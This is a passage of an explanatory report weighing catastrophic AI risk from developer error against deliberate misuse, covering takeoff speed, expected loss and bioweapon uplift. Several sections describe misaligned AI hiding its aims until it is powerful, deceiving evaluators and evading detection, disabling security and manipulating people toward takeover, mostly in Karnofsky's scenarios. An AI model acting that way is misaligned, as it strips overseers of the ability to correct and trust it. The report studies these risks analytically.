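# Catastrophic risk from AI: error by a few developers compared with deliberate misuse

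## What counts as developer error, deliberate misuse and concentration

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm at least as great as that of a major war or pandemic. People who take this possibility seriously disagree about where most of the danger lies. Some mainly fear that a small team will build something very powerful and cause a catastrophe by mistake. Others worry more about people who deliberately use AI to attack others or seize power. A third group thinks this division obscures the real causes, which they believe are competition and weak institutions. The disagreement matters because the remedies can conflict. Limiting the most capable systems to a few developers makes them harder for attackers to get, but it also means that a great deal depends on those developers not making mistakes.

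A *developer error* is an act or omission by those who build, test or run an AI system that causes harm they did not intend. Errors range from mistyping a number to selling a system before anyone understands it. Developers can still be to blame for unintended harm. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Cases in which a company foresees harm and goes ahead anyway are harder to classify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this "indifference". One of its examples is Ford, which knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision and calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall. This report counts such decisions as error because the harm was not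 the company's aim, although "error" is a poor word for a deliberate choice.

An *avoidable mistake* is a developer error that precautions known and available at the time would have prevented. After a self-driving Uber car killed a person in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI*). Engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. By contrast, the people who first put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators did not make an avoidable mistake, because they had no way of knowing that these gases would damage the ozone layer.

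*Deliberate misuse* is the use of an AI system by a person, group or state that intends the harm, whether inside or outside the developer. AI's contribution to such an attack is called *uplift*, meaning how much more the attacker can achieve with AI than without it. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, "marginal risk", as the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model can give a hacker a great deal of uplift but add almost no marginal risk if older models would have helped just as well.

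Some developers release their models with *open weights*, meaning that they publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs). Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter these models. Further training can often remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall copies once they have spread.

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit everything in its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

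*Structural risk* arises from competition, incentives and institutions, and cannot be traced to one actor's malice or mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify a danger as structural if it would stay about the same after a change in one person's behaviour, such as a criminal becoming less malicious or an engineer more careful. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

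A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Concentration of development* is the degree to which few organisations build and control the most capable AI. The cost of training is one reason to expect concentration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier system rose 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or roughly a thousandfold in total. Concentration can lead to *common-cause failure*, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or method. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one model, a fault in that model affects all of them.

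The time people would have to correct an error depends partly on how fast AI progresses. In a *fast takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman too quickly for society to respond. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems that automate research would speed up the development of better AI systems, which would speed up research further. They assume that capability will not leap ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it, but they assume no limit on how fast this could happen in calendar time.

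Writers don't agree on the threshold for a *catastrophe*, which they set anywhere from a million deaths to human extinction. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and they count people who lose their livelihoods in mass unemployment as affected. They reserve *existential risk* for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. An *irrecoverable loss* is one that leaves no chance to correct the error and try again. Extinction is the clearest example, and a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be another.

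### Two ways of sorting the risks

Google DeepMind classifies AI risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing it, as when, in Shah and colleagues' example, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. The classification is meant to group harms that call for similar countermeasures, and its four areas may overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its parameters.

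Whether a harm counts as misalignment or as a mistake depends on what it means for a machine to "know" something. Shah and colleagues settle this by asking where the reason for the harm lies. The harm counts as misalignment if the reason lies in the system or in the process that trained it, even when the system could not put the reason into words. It counts as a mistake if the reason lies in surroundings that the system could not see, as when a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. If engineers write a bad reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, the resulting harm therefore counts as misalignment, even though in everyday speech the engineers made a mistake.

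Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering handles mistakes well, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their work. But they use the word "mistakes" more narrowly than usual. Much human error falls under misalignment, one of the two areas they concentrate on, so their judgment about mistakes does not show that a leading laboratory thinks little of the danger from human error.

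*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead sorts risks by type of cause. Malicious use is intentional. AI races are structural, because competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems even though this serves nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs, systems that pursue goals against human interests, have a cause internal to the technology. Organisational risks come closest to developer error. They include bugs, leaks, thefts that better security would have stopped, and warnings that managers dismissed. In one of the paper's invented stories, a company's chief risk officer objects that its safeguards are too weak but is outvoted by the other executives, and terrorists later use the released model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The disaster required both the executives' decision, which was not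 meant to cause harm, and the terrorists' deliberate misuse.

Still, developer error does not fit entirely within organisational risk, or within any one of Google DeepMind's areas. For example, researchers at OpenAI once accidentally flipped the sign of the reward in a training run while tidying up their code, and the model was trained overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as an organisational accident. Under Google DeepMind's definitions it would be misalignment, since the fault lay in the reward.

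A flawed training method is different because everyone may carry it out exactly as planned. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but did not improve the answers. The second scheme would class this under rogue AIs, whose causes include the pursuit of a flawed measure of success.

A developer may also release a system too early. Google DeepMind's scheme has no category for that decision, so the label depends on what happens next. It is misuse if a criminal uses the system to do harm, and misalignment if the system itself goes wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues could classify the decision as organisational risk if the managers were careless, or as AI race if a rival was about to launch. Both groups of researchers were looking for places to intervene, so this is not a defect in either scheme.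 But a comparison of error with malice has to start from what people did and intended.

### One power failure, four causes

Suppose an AI system balances the electricity supply of a large region. One winter evening the grid fails, and fifty million people lose power for a week. The damage is the same in each of the following cases.

| What happened | Label | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
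|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An engineer at the developer entered the wrong limit for the load on the lines | Developer error | Mistake | Organisational risk |
| (b) The system pursued low costs at the expense of supply and hid the overloaded lines from its operators | Misalignment; whether also developer error is disputed | Misalignment | Rogue AI |
| (c) A thief stole the model, removed its safeguards and used it to attack the grid | Deliberate misuse | Misuse | Malicious use, helped by an organisational risk |
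| (d) The head of the company ordered the blackout to put pressure on a government | Deliberate misuse | No clear place | Malicious use |

Case (a) is clearly a developer error, and it was also avoidable if a routine second check would have caught the wrong number. In case (c), the company may have guarded its model badly, which would be a separate developer error, but a thief caused the blackout deliberately.

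Case (d) shows why deliberate misuse has to include insiders. Google DeepMind's definition requires the user to act against the developer's intent, but an order from the chief executive may well count as the developer's intent. Bengio and colleagues avoid this gap in their glossary by defining malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, whoever does it. The gap matters because, as Shah and colleagues themselves note, automation makes a bad actor less dependent on help from other people. A company head who once needed a hundred willing employees might need very few.

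People disagree about case (b). On one view it is a developer error, because people chose the reward, ran the training and connected the result to the grid. Bengio and colleagues lean this way, at least in their layout, since they place loss of control among "malfunctions", in the same chapter as ordinary unreliability. On the other view, "error" implies that somebody knew the right way to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat controlling rogue AIs as a more technical problem than the other risks, and even a careful company with an excellent safety culture could run into it. Alignment remains an open scientific problem, as the international report also says.

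Misalignment describes the system and developer error describes what people did, so a single blackout can involve both. That resolves part of this dispute, but not whether the error was avoidable. If tests had shown the system hiding things and the company connected it anyway, the mistake was avoidable. If no test could have shown it, one can still argue that the company could have taken the well-known precaution of not giving control of a power grid to a machine whose aims nobody can check. Given the same facts, people who accept that argument will count most disasters from misaligned AI as avoidable developer errors, while people who reject it will count far fewer.

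### Expected loss and the worst case

Analysts often compare dangers of different sizes by their *expected loss*, which is the probability of an event times the size of the harm if it happens. Where several outcomes are possible, they add up the products. As an invented example, suppose that over some decade one risk has a one-in-ten chance of killing a million people, and another has a one-in-80,000 chance of killing all eight billion. Each has an expected loss of 100,000 deaths.

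Humanity can't treat the two risks as equal in the way an insurer could, because an insurer's good and bad years average out over thousands of policies. After a million deaths, the survivors can investigate, change the rules and do better. Extinction leaves nobody to do that, and the count of eight billion deaths omits everyone who would have been born later. The small probability is also much harder to check. We can't use past cases to tell one in 80,000 from one in 8,000, and if the true figure is one in 8,000, the expected loss is ten times as large.

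The threshold for catastrophe affects which risk looks bigger. If the threshold is a million deaths, the first risk is 8,000 times as likely as the second to produce a catastrophe, but if it is extinction, the first risk does not count at all. Concentration can change both how likely an error is and how much harm it does, because fewer developers can make one, but more of the world is likely to depend on each developer's system.

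## The case that a developer's mistake is the greatest danger

Writers who consider developer error the greatest danger are mostly thinking about extinction, or another loss from which humanity would never recover. They think malice is unlikely to cause harm on that scale. Yudkowsky (2006) explained why in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which came out as a book chapter in 2008. He argued that hardly anyone would press a button knowing it would cause a global catastrophe, but people might readily press it if they were sure it did something else.

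Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought AI researchers could easily build a capable system by combining techniques that worked, without understanding how the whole thing operated, and trust that it would be friendly. He compared them to alchemists hoping to turn lead into gold, who couldn't say how much gold they would get or why the recipe shouldn't turn gold into lead. A civil engineer, by contrast, can promise that a bridge will hold at least thirty tons because she has chosen a design she understands. Yudkowsky thought that builders who didn't know how to make an AI friendly were not doomed as long as they recognised their ignorance.

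In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described such an accident. The makers of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, give it the wrong goals by mistake. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom put this fourth on a rough list of the most likely causes of extinction. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves) first. He ranked accidents with nanotechnology below attacks because careful engineers could prevent them, for instance by making the robots depend on a chemical not found in nature. If similar precautions worked for superintelligence, the same reasoning would make misuse the greater danger there too. The case for fearing error most therefore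 depends on showing that such precautions would not work for superintelligence.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the writers who followed them, the argument runs like this:

1. Control is hard to get right. Developers can give a highly capable AI system aims they did not intend and fail to notice.
2. One uncontrolled system is enough, if it is sufficiently capable, to kill everyone or take power from them for good.
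3. The loss allows no second attempt.
4. A malicious builder who lacks control gets the same result as a kind one, because neither of them decides what the system does.
5. Almost nobody wants human extinction, so malice on that scale is rare.

If all five are true and AI does destroy humanity, the likeliest culprit is a developer who meant no harm.

Most of the writing is about why control is hard. Yudkowsky distinguished two ways of failing, which can occur together. In a *technical failure*, the system does not work the way its builders think it does. He illustrated this with a story about the US Army that he warned may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon later found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed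 the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test had not revealed the problem because the new photographs had the same flaw.

Yudkowsky saw the same weakness in a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and then to seek it. Yudkowsky suggested that a superhuman system built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. The objection may well be right about the example, but reinforcement learning can produce the wrong goal too, as it did in the previous section's agent that learned to run to the coin's old position.

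In a *philosophical failure*, developers build the AI they intended to build, but their intention was mistaken. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who instruct an AI to bring about communism, or another political system they favour, expecting it to make people happy. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) pointed out that an AI with the fixed moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. These systems would not be misaligned in the sense used here, because they would pursue the aims their developers intended. Research that makes AI systems follow their developers' intentions more faithfully would make this kind of error worse.

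Newer accounts concentrate on training, because developers no longer write a system's goals by hand. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give the example of the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces and sets traps, behaviour they describe as "wanting" to win. As Lawfare summarises the book, any process that trains a system to succeed at hard tasks will train it to want things in this sense, and companies will struggle to choose what it wants. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Karnofsky compares training to natural selection, which rewarded humans for reproducing, yet humans invented birth control. He adds that human judges are sometimes wrong or confused, and that when they reward an answer that only looks good, they teach the system to deceive them.

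A system with the wrong aims could kill people without hating them. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system might have other uses for the energy and materials people need to live. It might also behave well until it was powerful, since its makers would shut it down if it showed its aims early. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a system indifferent to living things would have no reason to leave them alone, because the living world contains a great deal of energy it could use.

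Bostrom observed that people learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but that this method is useless against extinction, which allows no second attempt. Precautions have to rest on foresight. His historical example is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might accidentally ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because those responsible had to decide based on what they knew then.

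### What each premise contributes

In an invented example, a single builder completes a superintelligent system in each of 10,000 possible histories. One builder in a thousand wants extinction, and one well-meaning builder in ten loses control. Malice then causes extinction in ten histories, and error causes it in 999. The malicious builders succeed even if they lose control, because an uncontrolled system also causes extinction. Error remains the more common cause as long as the chance of losing control is greater than about one in a thousand, which is the share of builders who want extinction.

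So the ranking depends mainly on how hard AI is to control and how rare malice is. If control turned out to be easy, the danger would lie in what builders asked AI to do, and far more people want power than want extinction. Bostrom and Holden Karnofsky both turn to deliberate misuse when they suppose that control works. Bostrom imagined a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it to form a world government that permanently serves the group's values. Karnofsky thinks misaligned AI could turn out to be hardly a problem at all. In that case, he worries about an authoritarian government stealing a leading model, or companies selling AI to anyone who will pay, including people who use it to develop weapons that nobody can defend against.

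Malicious builders are rare partly because there are few builders. If a million people could run such a system and one in a thousand were willing to end the world, there would be a thousand such people, and one would be enough. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many people have access, a question Scott Alexander took up in a 2015 essay on open AI research. The wish for extinction is also less strange than the argument implies. Torres (2016) listed several kinds of people who might have it, including apocalyptic terrorists who believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, and environmental extremists who would sacrifice humanity for the biosphere. Such people exist, but hardly any of them could train a frontier model. The risk of deliberate misuse would be higher if they could steal or download one.

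If one uncontrolled system could not overpower everyone, developer error would be an industrial hazard. It might be common and expensive and kill many people, but it would not threaten extinction, and a biological attack could easily be worse. If people could recover and try again, errors might still cause most of the harm, but developers would learn something from each one, as aircraft makers have from plane crashes.

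The claim that a malicious builder without control gets no better a result than a kind one matters least to the ranking of the two dangers. It is most useful in arguments about policy, since a government that keeps superintelligence away from criminals and hostile states has achieved little if its own scientists can't control it either. The claim also applies only to systems that nobody controls. A weaker system may follow instructions well enough to help a terrorist without being able to escape or take over, so AI could be useful to attackers long before loss of control became a serious danger.

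### An avoidable mistake, or a mistake to build it at all

People who accept all five premises can still disagree about whether a more careful team would have succeeded. In 2006 Yudkowsky thought success was possible. He said that calling friendly AI impossible was a claim about every design anyone would ever think of, and that a single counterexample would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem could be solved but that nobody would get around to solving it in time. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore wanted to promote AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable while it improved itself. They doubted that governments could enforce a treaty against advanced AI, because its benefits and the competitive advantage it offered were too tempting. On this version of the argument, a catastrophe could be an avoidable mistake if researchers had already worked out the necessary precautions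 and the developer had ignored them.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had reached a much bleaker conclusion. He and Soares write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas). *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes their book as saying that a well-meaning, safety-focused Western company would do no better than anyone else, and as proposing a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) explained that from 2000 to about 2022 it had mainly done technical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI possible without catastrophe, but that it now concentrates on raising the alarm about the race to build it.

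On this second version, extra tests and better management would not save anyone, and the only known precaution is not to build the system. Building it is still an avoidable mistake in the sense defined earlier, since a company can always decline. But a company that declines protects nobody unless all the others decline too, so the argument is now about international agreement rather than careful engineering.

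*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches a similar conclusion for partly different reasons. It argues that any project trying to build a friendly AI today would have the same problems as MIRI's old plan to do so, and would probably turn out much worse. The project would have to settle deep questions about ethics on its own and would overlook safety problems that are hard to see. Some of its key people would be able to seize enormous power, and it would expose the whole world to a risk that most people had not agreed to. Better alignment techniques would not remove all of these difficulties, because they include philosophical failure on ethics and misuse of power by insiders.

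Evidence for one version often doesn't support the other. If a developer skips a standard safety test and its system does harm, that supports the view that carelessness is the problem, but it doesn't show whether a system that passed the test would have been safe. The more pessimistic view would gain support if careful teams kept applying the best available methods and the methods kept failing. In a 2023 talk, written up as *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel drew a related distinction between a "shipwreck", in which catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does, and a "tightrope", on which people can still prevent it. He recommended acting as if we are on the tightrope, however likely that is, because our actions matter only there. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence, although they sound as if they are describing a shipwreck.

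Their certainty is hard to justify. Ethics Unwrapped thought much of the book seemed plausible but noted how often it relies on parables and science fiction, and declined to judge the central claim because highly qualified experts disagree so strongly about it. Karnofsky, who fears the same kind of catastrophe, concedes that his own argument is far from conclusive and mentions estimates of the risk from misaligned AI that range from about 1% to about 99%. But the case for ranking error first doesn't require certainty. In the invented calculation, a one-in-ten chance of losing control was enough to make error a hundred times more likely than malice.

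### How fast AI would have to improve

A common objection is that the argument relies on an unstated assumption of a fast takeoff. If AI improved slowly, the first system to go wrong would face other systems almost as capable, along with people who had years of experience with slightly weaker ones, and it is hard to see how it could defeat them all. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky at length, and MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden, large increase in machine intelligence.

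Yudkowsky's first reason for expecting a jump is that a system that is good at AI research can make itself better at AI research, which lets it improve itself further. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction would grow by itself only once each fission caused, on average, more than one further fission, and the physicists had calculated that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers. Although they added material slowly and steadily, the reaction changed abruptly from dying out to growing. Yudkowsky expected a similarly sharp difference between an AI in which each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements and one in which it leads to 1.0006.

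The arithmetic partly supports him. If each improvement leads to *k* more, and *k* is below one, the first improvement produces 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in all, counting itself. For *k* = 0.9994 that is about 1,670, after which progress stops. For *k* = 1.0006 progress never stops, but it isn't necessarily fast, because the number of improvements per round doubles only about every 1,155 rounds. If a round takes a minute, doubling takes about 19 hours. If a round takes a week, because engineers have to run experiments and train a new model, doubling takes 22 years. Rounds in a reactor are extremely short, but in AI research their length depends on how much computing and testing each improvement needs, which we can't infer from the analogy. The analogy also assumes that *k* is fixed, although it would fall as researchers used up the easy improvements.

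Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged the problem of diminishing returns but still expected rapid progress. They argued that humans are merely the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, so there is no reason to think that intelligence gets much harder to improve just above our level. They also expected that what was missing was software. By the time someone found it, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the new AI at high speed.

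The hardware part of this argument has held up poorly. Training a frontier model takes a huge and growing amount of computing power, as the costs cited in the previous section show, and the breakthrough that would run on ordinary spare machines has not arrived. Yudkowsky once thought that the world lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, and he doubted that restricting supercomputers would help. He and Soares now want a worldwide halt that would involve monitoring computing hardware, which makes sense only if dangerous AI needs a lot of it. A weaker form of the original point still holds, since the machines that train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it.

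Self-improvement is less speculative than it was in 2010, because developers now use AI systems to write code and help with their research. If capability grows in step with computing power and research effort, as the Google DeepMind researchers assume, a lone programmer can't accidentally build superintelligence overnight. But a large company could still automate its research and make several years' progress in a few months. People who regard AI as a normal technology, which spreads through society at the pace of earlier ones, reject even this possibility.

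Karnofsky shows that a catastrophe might not require one sudden leap. In his story, AI improves over several years, and companies and armies adopt it step by step. Systems start to fake research data and steal money. By the time investigators have explained one incident, the companies have replaced the AI responsible with a better one. Many systems with unintended aims, rather than a single machine, gradually come to run companies and then countries, until people no longer decide anything important. Progress in the story is still rapid, and he allows that it could be faster in reality, but it only has to outpace government and public debate, which is much easier than outpacing every other AI in the world.

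### Whether people could correct their mistakes

Another objection is that AI progress is gradual, so weak systems will fail before strong ones do, and people will notice and fix the problem while the damage is still small. If AI were becoming harder to control, accidents should become more frequent long before one could kill everyone. On this view, humanity gets many attempts, and the premise that it gets no second attempt applies only to a final failure, which earlier failures would have taught people to prevent.

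The usual reply is that the last test differs from all the others. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that a system has little reason to attempt a takeover when it cannot succeed but strong reason when it is confident of winning, so good behaviour in the first situation is weak evidence of how it would behave in the second. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters' loyalty while he still had a throne to give away. He also describes a Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who looked unusually clean because he ran a sophisticated doping operation. If developers punish every deception they catch and then catch fewer, their systems may have become honest or may have become better at avoiding detection.

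This reply is strongest if AI goes quickly from having no chance of taking over to being almost sure of success. If there is a long period in between, some systems would presumably try and fail, and people would learn a lot from those failures. A system would also have to judge its chances accurately, without practice, against people looking for signs of a takeover attempt. But the period in between helps only if people respond to what they see. In Karnofsky's story, AI systems at a bank switch off its security so that another AI can rob it, and an AI rights party, apparently made up of people whom AIs have bribed or manipulated, takes over a small country. Many people demand a halt, but others call the incidents anomalies and insist that their country has to stay ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as real disasters that people were slow to believe in even after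 they had begun.

Developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them and their families, and this offers some protection. But self-interest fails when developers are mistaken about the danger, which is the situation the argument describes. Market pressure has a similar limit. Early in Karnofsky's story, it works well, and companies fix chatbots that insult customers or give false information because otherwise nobody would buy them. But customers can only punish faults they notice, and they would have nothing to complain about in a system that hid its aims until it was powerful.

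Even a developer who understands the danger may have too little reason to avoid it. A company that takes a one-in-a-hundred risk of extinction stands to gain most of the profit, while the other eight billion people bear nearly all of the risk. Bostrom made the general point that reducing existential risk benefits everyone, so markets will supply too little of it. A cautious developer may also doubt that waiting would help. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the dilemma: moving too fast could cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly could let someone less careful cause it. Each company can tell itself that it is the careful one. If ten companies can build a dangerous system and nine decide that the risk is too high, the tenth can still go ahead, and it will probably be the one that has underestimated the danger most.

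## The case that deliberate misuse is the greatest danger

Deliberate misuse can cause a catastrophe even if AI developers make no mistakes. If developers learn to control highly capable AI, their systems will do what people ask, and some people will ask for help with mass murder. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, assumes they have this control when he discusses misuse for destruction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and considers what would happen if anyone could rent a copy. He also calls loss of control a real risk, though not an inevitable one, and discusses it before misuse.

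### Motive and ability

Killing a great many people requires both the wish and the ability to do it. Amodei draws this point from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that more people might soon have both. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put destruction on that scale within reach of small groups or even individuals.

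Amodei adds that people who are able to release a plague may be especially unlikely to want to. Someone with that ability today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers may be able to carry out a school shooting, but not release a plague. An AI system that guided him through every step would make him able to do it, and he wouldn't have the scientist's reasons for restraint.

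A few people with scientific training have carried out deadly attacks. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease. Aum tried to produce anthrax and Ebola under Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but even he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

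Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that skilled people rarely want to kill. Amodei replies that we mostly see the attackers who succeed. If an attack demands great skill, the people who carry it out will be skilled, however rare the motive is among skilled people. He predicts that if AI removed the need for skill, many less able people would attempt such attacks, just as they already commit crimes that take little skill.

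In a hypothetical example, 50,000 people know how to make and release a pandemic virus, and one in a million of them wants to. The expected number of attackers is 0.05, so there is probably no attacker. AI then gives the same ability to a billion other people, of whom one in 100,000 wants to cause mass death. That makes 10,000 potential attackers, and if 999 out of every 1,000 give up or fail, ten still succeed. The increase comes mainly from there being 20,000 times as many newcomers as experts, and much less from the newcomers being ten times as likely to be malicious.

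### Cheaper and more frequent attacks

Much of this argument predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would let more people carry out a given attack, let them do it more often, and make more victims worth attacking. The report, which had 26 authors including Amodei, deliberately left out accidents and races between developers, so it does not claim that misuse is the greater danger.

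Brundage and colleagues used phishing as their main example. In phishing, a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up money or a password. Messages tailored to one victim work better than generic ones, but somebody has to research the victim and write them, so criminals had to choose between a few good attacks and many poor ones. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to ease that choice by letting a criminal send personal messages to huge numbers of people, perhaps in a language he didn't speak. They also thought AI might make people more willing to attack, because it would let them stay anonymous and keep their distance from the victims. That distance could be greater than a military drone operator's. Drone operators often develop post-traumatic stress, even though they are far from the people they kill, because they still have to watch them and pull the trigger.

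By 2026 Amodei worried more about a model coaching someone through a long process, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer, than about it reciting dangerous facts. Making a biological weapon involves obscure steps that can go wrong, and a beginner who gets stuck usually can't recover. A model that could help find and fix the problems over weeks or months would remove much of that difficulty.

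Increases in the number of attempts and in each attempt's chance of success compound, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 18%. If AI triples the chance of success per attempt, which Amodei thinks it may already have done in some areas of bioweapons work, the chance of at least one success rises to 46%. If AI also increases the number of attempts to 100, that chance rises to 95%, even though defenders still stop 97% of attempts on average.

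### Lone attackers, criminal groups and states

Expert advice is most useful to people who have no expertise, so lone attackers and small terrorist groups stand to gain the most from it. Criminal groups are better organised, but most of them want money, and releasing a plague would not earn them any. They are more likely to cause a disaster as a side effect. In one scenario that Brundage and colleagues invented, a gang uses AI to find new software flaws and locks the phones and laptops of tens of millions of people until they pay €300 each. The emergency countermeasures then wreck millions more devices and cause heating and lighting failures around the world, though the harm is still mainly expense and disruption.

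States already employ virologists and hackers, so they need AI's advice less. They matter most for attacks that are limited by resources. *Computers at Risk*, an influential 1991 report cited by Lawfare, warned of "high-grade threats", patient adversaries with plenty of money, staff and technology. A terrorist may be able to rent one genius-level AI, but running millions of them takes large data centres, and turning their designs into an army of drones takes factories. Governments can also pay to train their own frontier models or, as Brundage and colleagues warned, steal someone else's through espionage, so safeguards on a commercial chatbot do little to stop them.

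A government has little reason to release a disease that would also kill its own citizens. Amodei thinks that even dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks, and sees this as one of the few areas where international restraint on AI has some chance. He expects powerful states to use AI to seize or keep power instead, which worries him "substantially more" than destruction by small groups. To seize power, one actor has to become stronger than everyone else combined, so the main concern is the strongest actors. Destruction requires only that attacking be much easier than defending, so weak actors, who are far more numerous, can cause it too.

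### Whether enough people would try, and could

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that dangerous people might not use the ability AI gave them. A plague may infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed people may also lack the patience for months of laboratory work, even with AI guidance.

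Amodei considers this weak protection. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 spent much time and effort planning, so ideological terrorists may have the patience that loners lack. The kinds of murder people commit also change for no obvious technological reason. Serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, apparently because killers copied one another. Amodei would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk, over several years and across millions of people, of an attack that could kill millions.

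The least certain number in the argument is the share of people who want mass death and would work for months to achieve it. In the invented example it was one in 100,000. If it were one in a billion, there would be one potential attacker instead of 10,000, and that person might well fail. Nobody can measure a motive this rare in advance, and past attacks can't settle the question because nearly all of them required some skill or killed far fewer people.

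Would-be attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill. AI can't supply the materials or equipment, and other people can withhold them. Companies that make DNA to order could refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei points out that no US federal rule requires them to check orders for dangerous sequences. He cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports compulsory screening in addition to safeguards on AI. This barrier was weak when the researchers tested it, but governments could strengthen it without placing any controls on AI.

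### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

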